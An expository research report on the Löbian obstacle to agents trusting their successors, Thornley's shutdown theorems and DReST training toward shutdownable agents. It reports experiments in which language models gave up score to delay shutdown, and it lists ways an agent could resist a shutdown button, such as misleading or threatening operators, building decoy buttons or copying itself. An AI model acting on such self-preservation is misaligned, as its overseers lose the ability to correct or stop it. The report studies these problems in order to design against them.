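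Suppose the successor reasons from the same axioms as its parent and follows the same rule. The parent can't work out all the successor's actions in advance, and there would be little point in building a successor if it could. It knows only that the successor will have proved each action safe. To conclude that the actions are safe, it needs the principle that whatever these axioms prove is true. But here the parent meets the *Löbian obstacle*. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, it can prove "if the axioms prove this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe.

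### Löb's theorem line by line

Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ", where the agent believes whatever it can prove. The theorem uses four premises about the agent:

- *Self-reference.* For every sentence φ there is a sentence ψ that the agent can prove equivalent to "if I believe ψ, then φ".
- *Necessitation.* If the agent proves φ, it also proves Bφ.
- *Distribution*, or axiom K. The agent proves B(φ → χ) → (Bφ → Bχ).
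- *Positive introspection*, or axiom 4. The agent proves Bφ → BBφ.

Logicians call the last three the derivability conditions. Löb's theorem says that if such an agent proves Bφ → φ, then it proves φ. The agent proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ), by self-reference
2. B(ψ → (Bψ → φ)), by necessitation from 1
3. Bψ → B(Bψ → φ), by distribution from 2
4. Bψ → (BBψ → Bφ), by distribution from 3
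5. Bψ → BBψ, by introspection
6. Bψ → Bφ, from 4 and 5
7. Bψ → φ, from 6 and the assumption that Bφ → φ
8. ψ, from 1 and 7
9. Bψ, by necessitation from 8
10. φ, from 7 and 9

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 ≠ 0, then Bφ → φ amounts to "I don't believe that 0 ≠ 0", one way of saying "I am consistent". An agent that meets the four premises and proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 ≠ 0, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

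Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that authors sometimes leave self-reference off the list of premises, because any theory with enough arithmetic has it. In those cases, self-reference is an assumption of the framework.

### Full trust fails without introspection

The parent wants to prove Bφ → φ for every φ, which we can call *full trust*. By Löb's theorem, an agent with full trust that meets the four premises proves everything. But Richard Montague showed in 1963 that two of those premises are enough. As Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the result, Peano arithmetic (PA) becomes inconsistent if we add certain principles about knowledge to it. Here they are full trust and necessitation, and the proof takes four lines:

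1. λ ↔ ¬Bλ, by self-reference
2. Bλ → λ, by full trust
3. ¬Bλ, because by 1 and 2 Bλ would imply its own negation; so λ, by 1
4. Bλ, by necessitation from λ, which contradicts 3

Distribution and introspection don't appear, so they are redundant here. A designer who gives up introspection in order to keep full trust gains nothing.

The remaining conditions are all necessary, as these witnesses, assembled for this report, show. The table assumes that PA makes no false claims.

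| Condition dropped | Witness |
|---|---|
| Self-reference | A language in which Bφ just means φ |
| Necessitation | PA, with Bφ meaning "Robinson arithmetic (Q) proves φ" |
| Full trust | PA, with Bφ meaning "PA proves φ" |
| Consistency | An agent that proves every sentence |

In the first case, no sentence λ can exist, since it would be equivalent to its own negation. The second case works because, for each sentence, PA can prove that if Q proves it, it is true. Necessitation fails there because PA proves x + y = y + x and Q doesn't.

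In 1960 David Kaplan and Montague derived a similar contradiction by replacing necessitation with the premise that the agent knows each instance of full trust. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) studies this paradox in a logic without necessitation and finds that weakening that premise restores consistency. So an agent's knowledge can be reliable without the agent knowing that it is. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes a mathematician in this position, who accepts that whatever she knows is true but doubts that anyone could prove this mathematically.

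Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, finds a related conflict. Given some mild axioms, a theory that asserts its own truth and specifies a program that lists its theorems must be untrue.

### Trusting only one's own consistency

Suppose the agent only has to prove that it doesn't believe 0 ≠ 0. Montague's argument then no longer works, and distribution and introspection become necessary. The theorem now has six conditions, including the agent's actual consistency. Most of the witnesses come from Kurahashi's *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), which collects examples by several logicians.

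| Condition dropped | What Bφ means |
|---|---|
| Self-reference | φ is true in the world that the agent takes to be the real one |
| Necessitation | Q proves φ, where the agent itself reasons in PA |
| Distribution | PA proves φ, and φ is not the sentence 0 ≠ 0 |
| Introspection | φ follows from a consistent initial stretch of PA's axioms |
| The agent proves that it doesn't believe 0 ≠ 0 | PA proves φ |
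| Consistency | Anything, if the agent proves every sentence |

The first witness is a small model of standard belief logic. It has two worlds, w and v, and in both the agent takes v to be real. A sentence counts as proved if it is true in both worlds. Necessitation, distribution and introspection all hold, and the agent never believes a contradiction, because no contradiction is true in v. The agent can still be wrong, since a sentence may be true in v and false in w. A sentence equivalent to "I don't believe this" can't exist, because in v it would be true exactly when it was false.

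Andrzej Mostowski devised the example showing that distribution is necessary. In it, the agent believes φ (written Bφ) when PA proves φ and φ is not the sentence 0 ≠ 0. The agent can therefore trivially prove that it doesn't believe 0 ≠ 0. Necessitation holds because PA never proves 0 ≠ 0. Introspection holds because PA can check any proof of φ and so prove Bφ. Distribution fails. If it held, the agent, which believes 0 = 0 but not 0 ≠ 0, could infer that it doesn't believe "if 0 = 0, then 0 ≠ 0". PA would then prove that it can't prove this conditional, and therefore that it is consistent, which PA can't prove.

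Solomon Feferman's predicate, restated here, holds of a sentence when some consistent initial stretch of PA's axioms proves it. This predicate satisfies distribution but not introspection. Necessitation holds because any proof in PA uses finitely many axioms, and PA can prove each finite stretch consistent, though not all of them at once. For distribution, suppose one consistent stretch proves φ → χ and another proves φ. The longer stretch contains the shorter, so it proves χ. The agent can also prove that no consistent stretch proves 0 ≠ 0. Since necessitation and distribution hold, Löb's theorem then implies that introspection fails.

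Under Feferman's definition, finding a proof of φ isn't enough to confirm Bφ, because one must also know that the axioms used are consistent. Rosser's trick from the previous section avoids this problem. Let Bφ mean that some proof of φ has a smaller code than every proof of ¬φ. PA proves that 0 ≠ 0 fails this test, because 0 = 0 has a proof and only finitely many smaller codes need checking. In *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi explains that the other properties of such a predicate depend on how one numbers the proofs. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and separately Toshiyasu Arai, found numberings that preserve distribution. Arai also found one that preserves introspection, but no numbering preserves both.

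Since PA is in fact consistent, the definitions of Mostowski, Feferman and Rosser all pick out exactly the sentences that PA proves. Agents that use these definitions have the same beliefs as an ordinary PA agent and differ only in how they describe those beliefs. But all three definitions satisfy self-reference and necessitation, so by Montague's theorem none of them allows the parent full trust. Such an agent can prove that it will never believe 0 ≠ 0, but it can't prove in general that whatever it believes is true.

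### Jeroslow's redundancies

Whether distribution is necessary also depends on what "I am consistent" means. The statement David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used, "I never believe both a sentence and its negation", is stronger than the one above, and Mostowski's agent can't prove it.

A natural weakening of distribution requires only that if the agent proves φ → χ, then it proves Bφ → Bχ. Kurahashi shows that under this weaker condition, the agent still can't prove Hilbert and Bernays's consistency statement. But some Rosser predicate satisfies the weaker condition, necessitation and introspection, and with it the agent can prove that it doesn't believe 0 ≠ 0. So the weaker condition can replace distribution in the theorem about Hilbert and Bernays's statement, but not in the one about 0 ≠ 0.

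Jeroslow (1973), in *Redundancies in the Hilbert-Bernays derivability conditions for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, went further and argued that only versions of the third condition, introspection, are crucial. The argument uses a sentence σ that means "¬σ is provable". The version here follows Kurahashi. Suppose introspection is stronger than before, so that the agent proves φ → Bφ whenever φ is a statement that some search succeeds, such as "the agent has a proof of ¬σ".

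- The agent proves σ → Bσ by strong introspection, and σ → B¬σ by the definition of σ. If it also proves that it never believes both, it proves ¬σ.
- By necessitation it then proves B¬σ. That amounts to σ, so the agent is inconsistent.

Distribution plays no part, so with these stronger premises it is redundant. Necessitation remains, because Jeroslow keeps the hypotheses of the first incompleteness theorem.

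Kurahashi also leaves open whether each of Hilbert and Bernays's own 1939 conditions is still necessary if one also assumes necessitation, which nobody had settled.

A further premise is that these agents all reason in PA or something stronger. The mailing-list post *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic* notes that the derivability conditions fail for Q, although Q is strong enough for the first incompleteness theorem. The logician Dan Willard built consistent theories that prove their own consistency, in a suitable formulation. They can't prove that every two numbers have a product, and they are too weak to establish everything the usual proof of the second theorem needs.

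### Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics

Ahrenbach applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. These include necessitation, distribution and introspection, along with the principle that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. Adding self-reference makes them inconsistent. Ahrenbach insists on adding it, arguing that humans can reason about self-referential sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well.

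Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, LSEDᴿ and LSEDˢ, which both drop introspection for belief and restrict what the agent may believe. In LSEDᴿ, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ. In LSEDˢ, it must not *know* that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach counts a logic as safe if, for each of its operators, one of Löb's conditions fails or the operator allows contradictory beliefs. The safety proof gives a model in which belief lacks introspection.

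Feferman's predicate satisfies necessitation, distribution and belief in one's own consistency in a language with self-reference, so these principles of belief are compatible. But both logics also contain necessitation for knowledge and an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. With self-reference, these are exactly the premises of Montague's theorem, and the four-line proof, with "knows" in place of "believes", shows that both logics are inconsistent. Without self-reference, both are consistent, because they hold in a model with a single world where the agent knows and believes all and only the truths. But the standard logics that Ahrenbach rejects are also consistent without self-reference.

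Requiring necessitation only for belief, an obvious repair, fails for LSEDᴿ, according to a check made for this report. Let λ be the sentence "I don't know λ". Since whatever the agent knows is true, the agent proves λ, and therefore proves that it doesn't know λ. By necessitation it believes both, which the restriction on belief forbids.

The repair does make LSEDˢ consistent. Let belief be Feferman's predicate, and let the agent know nothing. Every axiom about knowledge then holds trivially. This example doesn't show whether the repaired logic also allows an agent with a reasonable amount of knowledge.

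Self-reference is easy to miss in this setting because modal logics usually treat "knows" as an operator like "not" rather than as a predicate of sentences. *Modality and axiomatic theories of truth I* notes that modal principles that seem unobjectionable for operators lead directly to paradox for predicates.

### What the proposed remedies give up

The most direct remedy is *descending trust*, where each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. We can start with PA and repeatedly add axioms stating that whatever the previous theory proves is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* calls such axioms reflection principles. An agent at level 5 can fully trust a successor at level 4, but an agent at level 0 has no lower level for its successor. This gives up necessitation, because the parent proves things its successor can't, as with PA and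 Q.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor, but this holds only if the successor is at least as strong a reasoner as its parent. The paper weakens the premise of full trust to approximate trust over a limited period.

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed *probabilistic reflection* in 2013. Their agent assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. To see which premise this gives up, let "believes" mean "assigns probability 1". The following check is new here:

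- *Full trust holds.* If φ has probability 1, then "I believe φ, but φ is false" has probability 0. If φ has a lower probability, the agent is certain that it does, so the sentence again has probability 0. Either way the agent is certain that Bφ → φ.
- *Necessitation fails.* Let λ say "the probability of λ is below 1". If that were true, the agent would be certain of it, and λ would have probability 1. So λ does have probability 1, and the agent is certain that it doesn't.

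The agent's mistake is as small as possible, since it is also certain that the probability of λ is above 0.999 and every other fraction below 1. Demski and colleagues note that the framework isn't computationally feasible.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical claims. It is computable but still far from practical. It learns to estimate its current probabilities and to trust its future ones, but only approximately, with errors that shrink over time. It therefore weakens both necessitation and full trust.

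Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for an agent that searches only for proofs up to some length k, if k is large enough. His proof assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound is enough, so the original premise was stronger than necessary. The theorem also lets two programs that read each other's code prove that they will cooperate.

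Demski and colleagues drop the framework assumption that the agent acts only on proofs. Their agent maximises expected utility, and they prove that it never strictly prefers to rewrite its own later choices. The most developed version of the theorem has five premises:

- Rewriting a later choice is worth the same as merely appearing to rewrite it, given that the agent would make the new choice anyway.
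- A rewrite changes only one choice, and can't force further rewrites.
- The agent knows its own decision procedure, though not what it will choose.
- The best choice in one situation doesn't depend on coordinating with the choice in another.
- The agent expects its future choice, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as the best choice it could specify now.

They say a fairness premise like the first is unavoidable, because without it the environment could punish agents for staying the same. A simple example, added here, is an environment that pays the agent $10 for rewriting itself and nothing for anything else. The last premise, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", largely replaces the earlier assumption of full trust. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they consider it too strong. *Tiling Without Omniscience*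 weakens it by allowing an error of ε, so the agent might prefer to rewrite itself, but by at most ε.

Not letting the agent change its basic way of reasoning can also avoid the problem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* would prefer research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, within which the system can still become very capable.

### Friedman and Sheard's map

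Each remedy above is one way out of an inconsistent list. Friedman and Sheard (1987), in *An axiomatic approach to self-referential truth*, found all the ways out for a list of twelve principles about truth. Several of the principles have the same form as the premises about belief, with "φ is true" in place of Bφ:

| Principle about truth | Counterpart for belief |
|---|---|
| If φ is true, then φ | Full trust |
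| If the theory proves φ, it proves that φ is true | Necessitation |
| If φ is true, then it is true that φ is true | Introspection |
| φ and ¬φ are never both true | Consistency of belief |

The other eight include the converse of each of the first three, and principles about "some" and "every".

Friedman and Sheard determined which of the 4,096 subsets of twelve principles are consistent. A subset is consistent exactly when it lies within one of nine maximal consistent sets, each of which comes with a consistency proof. The principles that a maximal set leaves out form a minimal correction subset, in the terms of the section on computer searches, so the nine sets also give every way to restore consistency without dropping more principles than necessary.

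Montague's theorem implies that no consistent set can contain the counterparts of both full trust and necessitation, and Löb's theorem implies that none can contain the counterparts of necessitation, introspection and consistency together. Scharp (2020), in *Conceptual engineering for truth*, counts 27 distinct paradoxes among the twelve principles.

The map is complete only relative to its background theory, which includes PA and three assumptions about truth, one of which is distribution. It therefore doesn't show what happens when distribution fails, and it doesn't cover Mostowski's predicate. Scharp argues that the background assumptions about truth should not be exempt from scrutiny, and adds them to the principles he questions.

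## Thornley's shutdown theorems, premise by premise

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about what an agent can prefer if it is to accept being switched off. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because an agent can usually achieve more by staying on.

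Thornley (2024) presents the theorems in *The shutdown problem* as a guide to solutions. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley therefore asks of each condition whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether doing so would help keep the agent shutdownable. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. The discussion is informal and doesn't give an example, for each condition, of an agent that meets the others and escapes the conclusion. The examples below were worked out for this report.

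### The three theorems

A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, and a *lottery* assigns probabilities to trajectories. In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can Leave the button alone, Prevent (make a press less likely) or Cause (make a press more likely). The theorem has six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
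- *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* Other things being equal, the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery.
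- *Transitivity.* Weak preference is transitive.
- *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a lower one.

Such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed to what happens when someone presses it, and reliably chooses Cause if it has the opposite preference.

The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*, which rules out preferential gaps. Under these assumptions, if the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. For example, suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory.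 It has a preference in the other 30 or more, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button.

The Third Theorem is about agents that give up early success to influence whether they are shut down. Trajectories A, B and C are equally long. A has less success than B early on and more later, while C has more than B early on and less later. A patient agent prefers A to B and B to C. Trajectory S matches B until someone presses the button and cuts it short. Given Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and a condition called *Pareto Indifference*, the agent prefers A to S or S to C. In the first case it gives up some early success to avoid shutdown, and in the second it does so to bring shutdown about. In Thornley's example, a moderately patient agent gives up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would lose it 101 facts at the next step.

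### Witnesses for the Second Theorem

All three premises of the Second Theorem are necessary. In each row below, the agent lacks a preference between X and Y and prefers X⁺ to X, but does not prefer X⁺ to Y.

| Premise dropped | X | Y | X⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Long, 2 facts | Short, 2 facts | Long, 3 facts |
| Transitivity | 10 expected facts | 10.8 expected facts | 11.5 expected facts |
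| Option Set Independence | Long, 5 facts | Short, 3 facts | Long, 8 facts |

The first agent gives each trajectory two scores. One is the number of facts, plus 10 if the trajectory is long, and the other is the number of facts, plus 10 if it is short. X scores (12, 2), Y scores (2, 12) and X⁺ scores (13, 3). The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another when both expected scores are at least as high. These preferences are transitive and don't depend on the menu, but there is a gap in all 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. By Schmeidler's theorem, such an agent must violate one of the theorem's other premises, and this one violates openness.

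The second agent ignores differences of one expected fact or less. It treats X and Y as tied, and Y and X⁺ as tied, but prefers X⁺ to X.

The third agent uses a version of *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2010. Armstrong's agent adds a correcting term to its utility so that shutting down is always worth as much as staying on. The version in the table raises the value of short trajectories until the best short option on the menu ties with the best long one. The correction is 2 when the menu is X and Y, and 5 when it is X⁺ and Y, so the agent is indifferent both times. When the menu is X and X⁺, there is no short option to correct, and the agent prefers X⁺.

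Because these preferences vary with the menu, Completeness and Transitivity have to be restated for each menu. The agent meets both restated conditions because it ranks the options on any one menu by a single number. For the same reason, the theorem still holds within a single menu. If all three options are available, the correction is 5, so the agent prefers Y to X and no longer lacks a preference between them.

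Which premise an agent violates can depend on how indifference is defined. In a follow-up paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley defines preference as reliable choice. A lack of preference counts as indifference only if any improvement or worsening of either option would create a preference. Otherwise it is a preferential gap. With these definitions, a similar theorem needs only Completeness, because the definition of indifference makes a separate Transitivity premise unnecessary. The agent that ignores small differences then violates Completeness, although its behaviour has not changed.

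### Witnesses for the First Theorem

Suppose the agent discovers 10 facts if the button stays unpressed and none if someone presses it. The chance of a press is 10% if the agent chooses Prevent, 50% if it chooses Leave and 90% if it chooses Cause. An agent that maximises expected facts meets all six conditions and chooses Prevent, which yields 9 facts on average, over Leave, which yields 5.

Each agent below violates only one condition. Every one of them prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one, but doesn't reliably choose Prevent.

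| Condition dropped | How the agent ranks its options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | By expected facts, minus 100 for choosing Prevent or Cause | Chooses Leave |
| Backward Induction | By expected facts, but it treats all three actions as leading to the same lottery | Three-way tie |
| Better Chances | By the worst outcome that has any chance of happening | Three-way tie |
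| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | By a weighted average of facts, in which a press after Prevent counts 100 times | Chooses Leave |
| Transitivity | By expected facts if both lotteries are certain to involve the same action towards the button; all other pairs tie | Three-way tie |
| Option Set Independence | By expected facts if every lottery on the menu is certain to involve the same action towards the button; otherwise everything on the menu ties | Three-way tie |

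The agent that violates Backward Induction predicts what would follow each action but doesn't use the predictions. It has to make them because the theorem refers to its predicted lotteries.

In the fourth row, Prevent is worth (0.9 × 10)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 0.8 facts, compared with 5 for Leave. A press is worth nothing after either Prevent or Leave, so the agent doesn't mind having tried to manipulate the button. Better Chances also holds, because raising the chance of the better of two lotteries always raises a weighted average.

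In the last row, the other conditions again apply to each menu separately. Armstrong's own agent is not a witness here, because it never prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one, and the First Theorem applies only to agents with such a preference.

The agent that looks only at the worst outcome would choose Prevent if Prevent were certain to work. An agent that looks only at the best outcome doesn't have this problem. If it chooses Leave, there is always some chance that someone will press the button and some chance that nobody will, so the best possible outcome is at least as good as under Prevent or Cause.

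The proof uses only one half of Better Chances: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X. The other half is redundant. The half the proof uses must be stated with strict preference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, states it with weak preference, so a higher chance of X need only be at least as good as a lower one. The worst-outcome agent satisfies this version and all the other conditions, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as restated there.

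Two framework assumptions are also necessary. The first is that trying to influence the button uses none of the agent's resources. If choosing Prevent uses up half the agent's time, it finds 5 facts instead of 10 when the button stays unpressed. Prevent is then worth 4.5 facts, so an ordinary maximiser chooses Leave. Thornley points out this assumption and introduces the Third Theorem partly in response to it. The second is that the agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one. Without this assumption, the agent could prefer Prevent and still choose at random.

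### Witnesses for the Third Theorem

The Third Theorem still applies to an agent that ignores small differences. Suppose the agent ignores differences of one fact or less, but prefers A to B and B to C. Then A exceeds C by more than two facts. If the agent doesn't prefer A to S, S is at most one fact below A, so it exceeds C by more than one fact. The agent therefore prefers S to C, as the theorem implies. So the theorem holds even if Transitivity is replaced with a weaker premise that allows a uniform threshold.

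To show that Transitivity is still necessary, we can use an agent that compares trajectories of the same length by the total number of facts discovered and treats all trajectories of different lengths as tied. If we count those ties as preferential gaps instead, the agent shows that Completeness is necessary. An agent that counts only the facts it discovers at the first step shows that patience is necessary, and the agent with the menu-dependent correction shows the same for Option Set Independence.

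Pareto Indifference is redundant once we state the theorem in terms of particular trajectories. Under this premise, the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same success at every step and the same time of shutdown. Thornley uses it to represent each trajectory as a list of numbers. But Completeness and Transitivity alone imply that if an agent prefers trajectory A to B and B to C, then for any trajectory S, it prefers A to S or S to C.

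### From a witness to a design

A witness is a first sketch of a design, because it describes preferences that avoid the theorem's conclusion, but it may not describe an agent that anyone would want to build. Four of the six witnesses for the First Theorem only produce a tie, so the agents they describe might still choose Prevent.

Some witnesses are useless as agents. An agent that considers only the best outcome doesn't care whether its chance of success is 1% or 99%, and one that ignores its predictions can't plan. Thornley rejects violations of Better Chances and Backward Induction for reasons like these. Thornley finds impatience more promising, but less patient agents tend to be less useful.

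Others are hard to train. The penalty in the table works because the agent recognises every attempt to manipulate the button. Thornley points out that an agent could also mislead its operators, threaten them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Training it against each of these might teach it a list of specific aversions rather than a general one. The aversion might also be too weak. With 1,000 facts at stake instead of 10, Prevent is worth 900 − 100 = 800, while Leave is worth only 500.

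Thornley finds it hard to see how violating Transitivity or the condition about shifted lotteries could keep an agent shutdownable. The agent with the weighted average does reliably leave the button alone, but only if it can tell which presses follow an attempt to prevent them, so training it would raise the same difficulty as the penalty does.

Utility indifference has a different weakness, which is that the agent won't give up anything to repair a broken shutdown button. If the agent would discover 10 facts when left on, the correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so it won't give up a fact either to prevent a press or to fix the button. Thornley sees some promise in the approach, but cites Nate Soares and colleagues, who found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable.

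### Thornley's proposal

Thornley chooses to give up Completeness, and proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent prefers a better long trajectory to a worse long one, but lacks a preference between any long trajectory and any short one.

The witness with two scores has preferences of this kind, but they aren't enough to stop it from giving up a fact to make shutdown less likely. Suppose Leave gives equal chances of a short and a long trajectory, with 3 facts either way. Prevent gives a 10% chance of the short one and a 90% chance of the long one, but with only 2 facts either way. The expected scores are (8, 8) for Leave and (11, 3) for Prevent, so the agent has no preference between them and might choose Prevent.

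Thornley therefore wants agents to satisfy *Neutrality* as well. When two lotteries have the same possible lengths, a neutral agent reliably chooses one that is better at some lengths and at least as good at the rest, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. It chooses Leave because Leave gives 3 facts instead of 2 at either length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST implies a version of Neutrality if some further conditions hold. People would then need to ensure that interfering with the button always uses up something the agent values.

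The redundant half of Better Chances can make a neutral agent prefer an almost certain early shutdown with nothing achieved, as a calculation made for this report shows. Let Y be a long trajectory with 4 facts. Let X be a 1% chance of a long trajectory with 5 facts and a 99% chance of a short one with none. The agent must choose between a 50% and a 25% chance of X, with Y otherwise. The higher chance of X gives slightly more expected facts if the trajectory is long, and both options give none if it is short. If the agent compares lotteries of a single length by expected facts, Neutrality makes it choose the higher chance. The redundant half of Better Chances then implies that it prefers X to Y. A designer who wants Neutrality can avoid this by rejecting that half of the condition.

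Neutrality also limits what an agent can achieve. Thorstad argues that agents often should prefer longer lives, because they can use the time to do more good. In a simple game where pressing a button extends play and gives access to more coins, an agent trained to be neutral in this way still chooses the short game about half the time, however many coins it misses.

### Would the agent complete its preferences?

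Even if training produced an agent with preferential gaps, the agent might have reason to close them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using the example of two people who share a pizza and will get offers to exchange it. The pair accepts an offer only if both people prefer the new topping.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
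| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can be stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they can agree that each will give up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which is better for both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with preferences like these has a reason to commit in advance to more complete preferences.

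Their argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The witnesses for the Second Theorem fit this pattern, with A as X, B as X⁺ and C as Y. The objection therefore also applies to the agent that ignores small differences, even though that agent violates Transitivity rather than Completeness.

In the comments, Thornley replied that the argument assumes a short-sighted agent. An agent could instead follow the *Caprice Rule*, which forbids a series of trades if another available series would end with something better by at least one of the agent's utility functions and worse by none. If the pair know that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, this rule stops them from keeping the mushroom. They have nothing to gain from an agreement, and their preferences can stay incomplete.

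Wentworth answered that an agent usually doesn't know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that the agent can assign probabilities to future offers and treat each choice as a lottery. Thornley also conceded that an agent might be indifferent to completing its preferences, and that this was still a problem.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) gives a more formal reply. Under Petersen's rule, the agent chooses among the currently acceptable plans, except any that were previously worse than another of those plans. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule, and knows its possible choices and their probabilities, never ends up with a plan that is strictly worse than another available plan. Incomplete preferences therefore don't force an agent to waste opportunities.

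Petersen also asks whether repeated choices would gradually remove the gaps, a process he calls *trammelling*. He gives a conceptual argument, not a proof, that they would not if the agent knows in advance which choices it will face. If unexpected options appear, some gaps can close. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into classes, and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class, the agent's choice remains open between at least one option from each class. Under Thornley's proposal the classes would be lengths of life, so a gap would remain between the best short life and the best long one. The result doesn't cover cases that combine unexpected options with chance events.

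Wentworth objected that shutdown depends on how the agent behaves after it has chosen. The agent might pick at random between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the plan. Petersen agreed that his rule alone wouldn't make an agent shutdownable and said that Thornley's other conditions are needed for that, but he had not yet analysed an agent that follows all of them.

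### Training results

Thornley and several collaborators train for POST with a reward called DReST, which shrinks each time the agent repeats a length in the same situation. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and doing as well as possible at each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* shows that simple agents can learn to do this in gridworlds, which are small games played on a grid.

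Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. They measure neutrality by how evenly an agent chooses between lengths, where 1 means equally often. They measure usefulness as a share of the best possible score at the chosen length, which leaves out the loss that worries Thorstad. In new gridworlds, two kinds of DReST agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also 11% and 17% more useful, perhaps because random choice kept them from overfitting to the training games.

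In one early test on language models, the average probability of paying to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for one model and from 42% to 23% for another. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of the early results. In October 2026 they published an update with larger models, randomised order and written reasoning before each answer.

The models trained on 2,048 prompts, most of which asked them to choose both when to shut down and how good their work would be. On new prompts of this kind, the DReST models scored at least 0.99 for usefulness and between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06 for neutrality.

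Another test checked whether this training also produced Neutrality, which it had not directly rewarded. In one example, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a later one with a score of 9. It can raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral model would always refuse. A second set of prompts offered smaller gains. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

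| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all four still gave up score to delay shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. The effect doesn't seem to be mere randomness, because two of the models fell below 50% when the gains were small, and randomness would only push the rates towards 50%. The DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time, on average, when doing so improved the score at one length or both and lowered it at neither.

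## Shutdown results that rest on the agent's beliefs and information

Thornley's theorems are about what an agent prefers, but whether it accepts shutdown also depends on what it believes. An agent that expects to do well by staying on may still let someone switch it off if it thinks that person knows better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a theorem about such an agent in *The Off-Switch Game*.

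### The off-switch game

An agent is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the agent only has a probability for each value it might take. The agent wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three options:

- *Act* at once, which yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Wait*, which means proposing the action and letting the human decide. This yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if the human switches the agent off.

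A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Writing E for the average over the agent's probabilities, the theorem is that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

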